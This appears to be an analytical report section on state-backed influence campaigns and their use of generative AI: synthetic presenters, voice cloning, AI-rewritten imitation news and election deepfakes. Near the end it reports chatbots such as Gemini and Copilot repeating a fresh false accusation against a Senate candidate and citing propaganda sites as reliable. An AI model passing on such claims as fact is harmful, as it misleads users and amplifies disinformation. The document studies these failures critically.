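Views and likes measure impact only roughly. Someone can watch a video and reject it, and a video with 80 views may have reached a journalist who repeats the claim to thousands of people. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents an alternative measure in an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University. Warren and Linvill studied 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president's supposed luxury purchases, spread by a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. Each story had a telltale word.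 For instance, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together until the campaign claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on the brand's jewelry.

The researchers could therefore count the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy and calculate what share also contained the story's distinctive word, before and after the story appeared. In the week after its release, a story made up about 8% of the conversation about him on average. The measure is imperfect because a post debunking the jewelry story also contains the word "Cartier". But Linvill considers the share of the conversation important in itself, because a campaign can change what people talk about, and what politicians think the public believes, without changing anyone's mind.

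This test would be hard to run on most of DRAGONBRIDGE's output. The network generally comments on news that millions of people are already discussing, so its posts about campus protests contain no word that would distinguish them from everyone else's. The Russian campaign also focused more on distribution, placing its stories with influencers whose followers were inclined to believe them. On the published evidence, DRAGONBRIDGE spent its money on accounts and synthetic presenters and never found an effective way to distribute its content, at least on YouTube.

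## AI in election interference and imitation news

DRAGONBRIDGE prepares for elections in advance, and Butler writes that its election videos are generally better than its hurried responses to the news. Taiwan's election on January 13, 2024 is therefore a good test of what the network could do with AI when it had time to prepare.

### Taiwan, January 2024

In the days before the vote, DRAGONBRIDGE posted thousands of YouTube videos and comments about a document containing a false "secret history" of Tsai Ing-wen, Taiwan's outgoing president. In the videos, AI-generated hosts with synthetic voices spoke to the camera as if presenting the news. Some looked real at first glance, while others were obviously computer-animated.

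The operators hosted the document elsewhere online and linked to it and to their own videos in comments under other people's videos. They pushed the same story on X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Medium and smaller forums. The network's channels usually lacked subscribers, and the comments could reach people who were watching something else. But Google saw practically no engagement from real users and closed the channels. Taiwanese newspapers gave the campaign some publicity but noted how few people had watched. As of June 2024, it was the largest DRAGONBRIDGE campaign using generative AI that Google had seen.

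The network also made election videos in its older style, including one with a song telling people not to vote for Tsai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP).

Other pro-China material relied on supposed leaks. *Poll Vaulting* (Vanderlee and Collier, 2024), Mandiant's assessment of threats to that year's elections, describes a dubious DNA report offered as proof that the DPP's candidate, Lai Ching-te, had an illegitimate child. Documents and audio recordings supposedly showed that Lai had spied on DPP officials for the government. Mandiant hadn't checked the materials itself, but official statements and credible press reports indicated that they were probably false. Lai won the election. Like the "secret history", these stories depended on people believing a document, and a lifelike presenter does little to help with that.

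### What Google and Mandiant expected of 2024

Vanderlee and Collier published their assessment in April 2024, when more than two billion people were expected to vote that year in some 50 countries. They treated deepfakes as one of many threats, including stolen data and attacks that flood a website with traffic until it fails. They thought the most serious incidents combined several methods. In 2020, for example, Iranian operators stole American voters' contact details and used them to send threatening messages in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right group. They also made a video featuring the stolen data to support a false claim about weaknesses in the election system. AI could have improved the video, but the operators used stolen data to make the threats personal.

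Vanderlee and Collier considered Russia the greatest risk to elections in the United States, Britain and the European Union. They also described a pro-China network that posed as independent organizations and reposted a TikTok deepfake of the actor Morgan Freeman criticizing President Biden. They concluded that "impacts to elections are not a foregone conclusion", because many of these groups had tried hard and achieved little.

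Jamie Collier similarly argued in Infosecurity Magazine that people should weigh their fears about AI against existing cyber threats. Adams, an analyst at the security company Secureworks, told the magazine that AI was unlikely to make a major difference in the American election, because the hard part was finding a story that would spread and affect voters. Another contributor expected deceptive manipulation "like never before".

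Butler thought it highly likely that DRAGONBRIDGE would respond to the American election with videos prepared in advance. The network hadn't explicitly supported any candidate in earlier American elections. It criticized both presidential candidates in 2020, and in 2022 it promoted a video portraying voting as a waste of time. Mandiant's later *Q3 2024 EAC Threat Briefing* (2024), prepared for the federal Election Assistance Commission, listed generative AI alongside networks of social media accounts and slanted news sites as ways to disrupt domestic politics.

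Google's later reports provide only indirect evidence about these forecasts. Its removals of channels from a network that is probably DRAGONBRIDGE nearly tripled in the third quarter of 2024, just before the US election. That fits Butler's prediction, but the increase may have had little to do with the election, which Google didn't list among the channels' subjects. GTIG's January 2025 study also covered 2024 but couldn't measure an effect on voters.

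### OpenAI's findings before the American vote

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) is a useful comparison with Google's report because it draws on another company's logs and also tracks some of the output on social media. OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January, four of which had produced at least some election content.

| Network | Election content | Response OpenAI observed |
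|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035, from Iran | Articles and comments on the US election, among other subjects | Few or no likes, shares or comments on most posts |
| Accounts from Rwanda | Comments on Rwanda's election, posted on X | Few or no likes, shares or comments on most posts |
| Zero Zeno, an Israeli company | Comments on India's elections | No separate figure; OpenAI stopped the activity in under 24 hours |
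| A2Z, mainly concerned with Azerbaijan | Comments on the European Parliament elections in France | Few or no reactions to most posts, but some replies from real people |

OpenAI found that none of the four had built a sustained audience by using its models, and put them all in Category Two of the six-step Breakout Scale. The Iranian operation gained little from spreading its content across many outlets. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) reports that the group published articles on five websites and posted comments through more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram, in English and Spanish.

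OpenAI's finding agrees with Google's, but it has limits. OpenAI published it about four weeks before the American election, so it can't cover the end of the campaign. OpenAI also stopped Zero Zeno's Indian activity so quickly that the operation hardly had time to find an audience. After OpenAI cut off A2Z's access, the operation's known accounts were inactive through the European, British and French election periods. That suggests the operators depended on the model to produce their posts, even though the posts attracted few people.

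A hoax *about* AI, involving a supposed Russian troll, got the most social media reach and press interest of any case in OpenAI's report. People were evidently more interested in the idea of a propaganda bot than in what such bots wrote.

### CopyCop and DCWeekly

Imitation news sites need text that looks ordinary, and language models are good at producing it. CopyCop's fake sites pose as American and European outlets. Some of its rewritten stories still contain instructions to a language model, which are unusually direct evidence of AI in published propaganda. But the instructions remain only in articles that nobody cleaned up, so they can't show how much of CopyCop's output came from a model.

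Rewriting real news probably also helps disguise fabricated reports. A steady supply of recognizable stories makes a site look like a working newspaper, so a fabricated report among them looks less suspicious than it would on a site that publishes only inventions.

The effect of AI is easier to measure on DCWeekly.org, a Russian-backed propaganda site, because its operators started using AI partway through its life. BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed the site in December 2023. In *Generative propaganda*, a *PNAS Nexus* study, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after the change. They examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site's output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. They also ran a survey experiment to compare how people responded to articles from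 each period. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports that the AI-assisted articles were no less credible or persuasive.

This is the best independent evidence on what a language model does for such a site. It supports Google's reports of productivity gains and indicates that readers didn't notice a fall in quality. The output figure is a less certain measure of AI's effect, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes at the site, such as new staff or a bigger budget. The survey also gave the articles an audience, which many influence campaigns fail to get.

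HaiEnergy, a pro-China campaign that Mandiant links to a Shanghai public relations firm, distributed its articles without needing AI. Vanderlee and Collier describe how it used two supposed press release services to place them on dozens of subdomains of real American news outlets, so a reader who checked the web address would have seen a familiar name. HaiEnergy also financed at least two small protests in Washington in 2022, then used videos of them as material for its stories. A language model could have written the articles more cheaply, but it couldn't have given the campaign access to those subdomains or provided people to protest.

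### Operation Overload and Russia's return to the West

Operation Overload uses footage of real journalists to make false messages seem credible. In the cases Google described in May 2026, the operators started with a clip from a genuine vertical video of a journalist reporting the news. They then added their own montage, with a voiceover that sounded like the same journalist delivering a false message. Viewers see the real journalist first, so they have little reason to suspect that the words that follow are someone else's.

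Operation Overload had long made fake videos under the names of media organizations and other well-known institutions, and Google considered its suspected use of voice cloning an advance on this. Before voice cloning, the operators could copy a broadcaster's logo, but they would have needed a good impersonator to imitate a reporter's voice.

This campaign is Google's only detailed example of "digital consensus" fabricated at scale, and Google doesn't say how many videos, accounts or viewers it involved. It also illustrates "consensus" poorly, because a cloned journalist is a single trusted voice. A thousand invented commenters who seemed to agree would have been a better example.

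The following month, GTIG's Sadowski and Wahlstrom (2026) argued in *The Bear Necessities* that Russian influence operations, which had focused almost entirely on Ukraine since 2022, were returning to their older targets, above all the United States and Europe. Operation Overload itself had emerged to support the war and then moved on to other Russian aims. Sadowski and Wahlstrom warned that activity against the European Union and NATO might intensify, and noted that Russian operators regularly target elections in countries where they are already active.

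Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) writes that pro-Russia operators increasingly use AI for planning, research and content creation, but it adds no new AI case and refers readers to its AI reports. Its account of distribution is more informative. Established parts of the Russian network send traffic to new ones, so a new channel can start with followers. JokerDNR, a pro-Russia hacktivist persona, promoted the Telegram channel of another persona, Solntsepek, when it launched. State media also spread stories from covert operators. DRAGONBRIDGE's YouTube channels had no comparable help with distribution.

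Imitating the press appears to have become much more common. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, reports in *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* that Russian use of the tactic against the West rose 850% in a year. The size of the increase may partly reflect a low starting point, but the increase is consistent with what Sadowski and Wahlstrom describe.

### The Talarico video

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a man claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate. He accused Talarico of misconduct, but both the accusation and his identity were false. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported the next day that the real person whose name the video used said he wasn't the man on screen.

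The video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. That figure comes from Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the invented stories about Zelenskyy's luxury purchases. In 2024, the campaign had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president.

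The Associated Press reported more of the evidence in *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026). Darren Linvill of Clemson found that accounts sharing the recent material had also shared earlier Storm-1516 videos. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated the Talarico video. He called another clip, a fake newscast about the Ohio Senate candidate Sherrod Brown, a "fairly low-tech fake". Copies of the videos, some with hundreds of shares, were still online a week after the Talarico video first appeared.

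Russia was suspected of other efforts before the midterms as well. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, told Politico that Russia was running an online campaign to discredit candidates for Congress.

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, although the pages it cited didn't mention the matter. A chatbot could truthfully have answered that a video had accused him, but a useful answer would also have warned that the video was probably fake.

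Brandt attributes the failure to a data void, a period when people are asking about something that reliable sources haven't yet covered, so a search finds mostly the false story. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited without trying to influence the chatbots. Russian operators had tried for years to get their stories into channels that people already trusted. Brandt's examples are unwitting freelance journalists in 2020 and paid American influencers in 2024. A chatbot's answer can serve the same purpose without the operators having to recruit or pay anyone.

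Chatbots don't always fail in this way. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several of them why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. All of them rejected the premise, and Gemini identified the claim as Russian disinformation. But the shelling happened in June, and fact-checkers had addressed the story by the time NPR published in August, whereas the Talarico claim was less than a day old.

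An earlier test suggests that time alone isn't always enough. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reports that NewsGuard gave each of ten chatbots 57 prompts about stories from fake local news sites run by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 32% of the 570 answers and often cited Dougan's sites as reliable. NPR's result is much better, but the two tests used different questions and models, so they can't show how much chatbots improved. They do show that an imitation news site with few human readers can still spread false stories if a chatbot treats it as a source.

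GTIG's count of operators' prompts would not include a Texas voter's question to Gemini about Talarico. The voter has no connection to Russia and the question is reasonable, but Gemini's answer can still help Storm-1516, even if the group has no Gemini account.

NewsGuard's test shows that the tools gave false answers, but it does not show how many voters asked them about Talarico. To find out, Google and Microsoft would have to search their records for ordinary users' questions about him and check the tools' answers.
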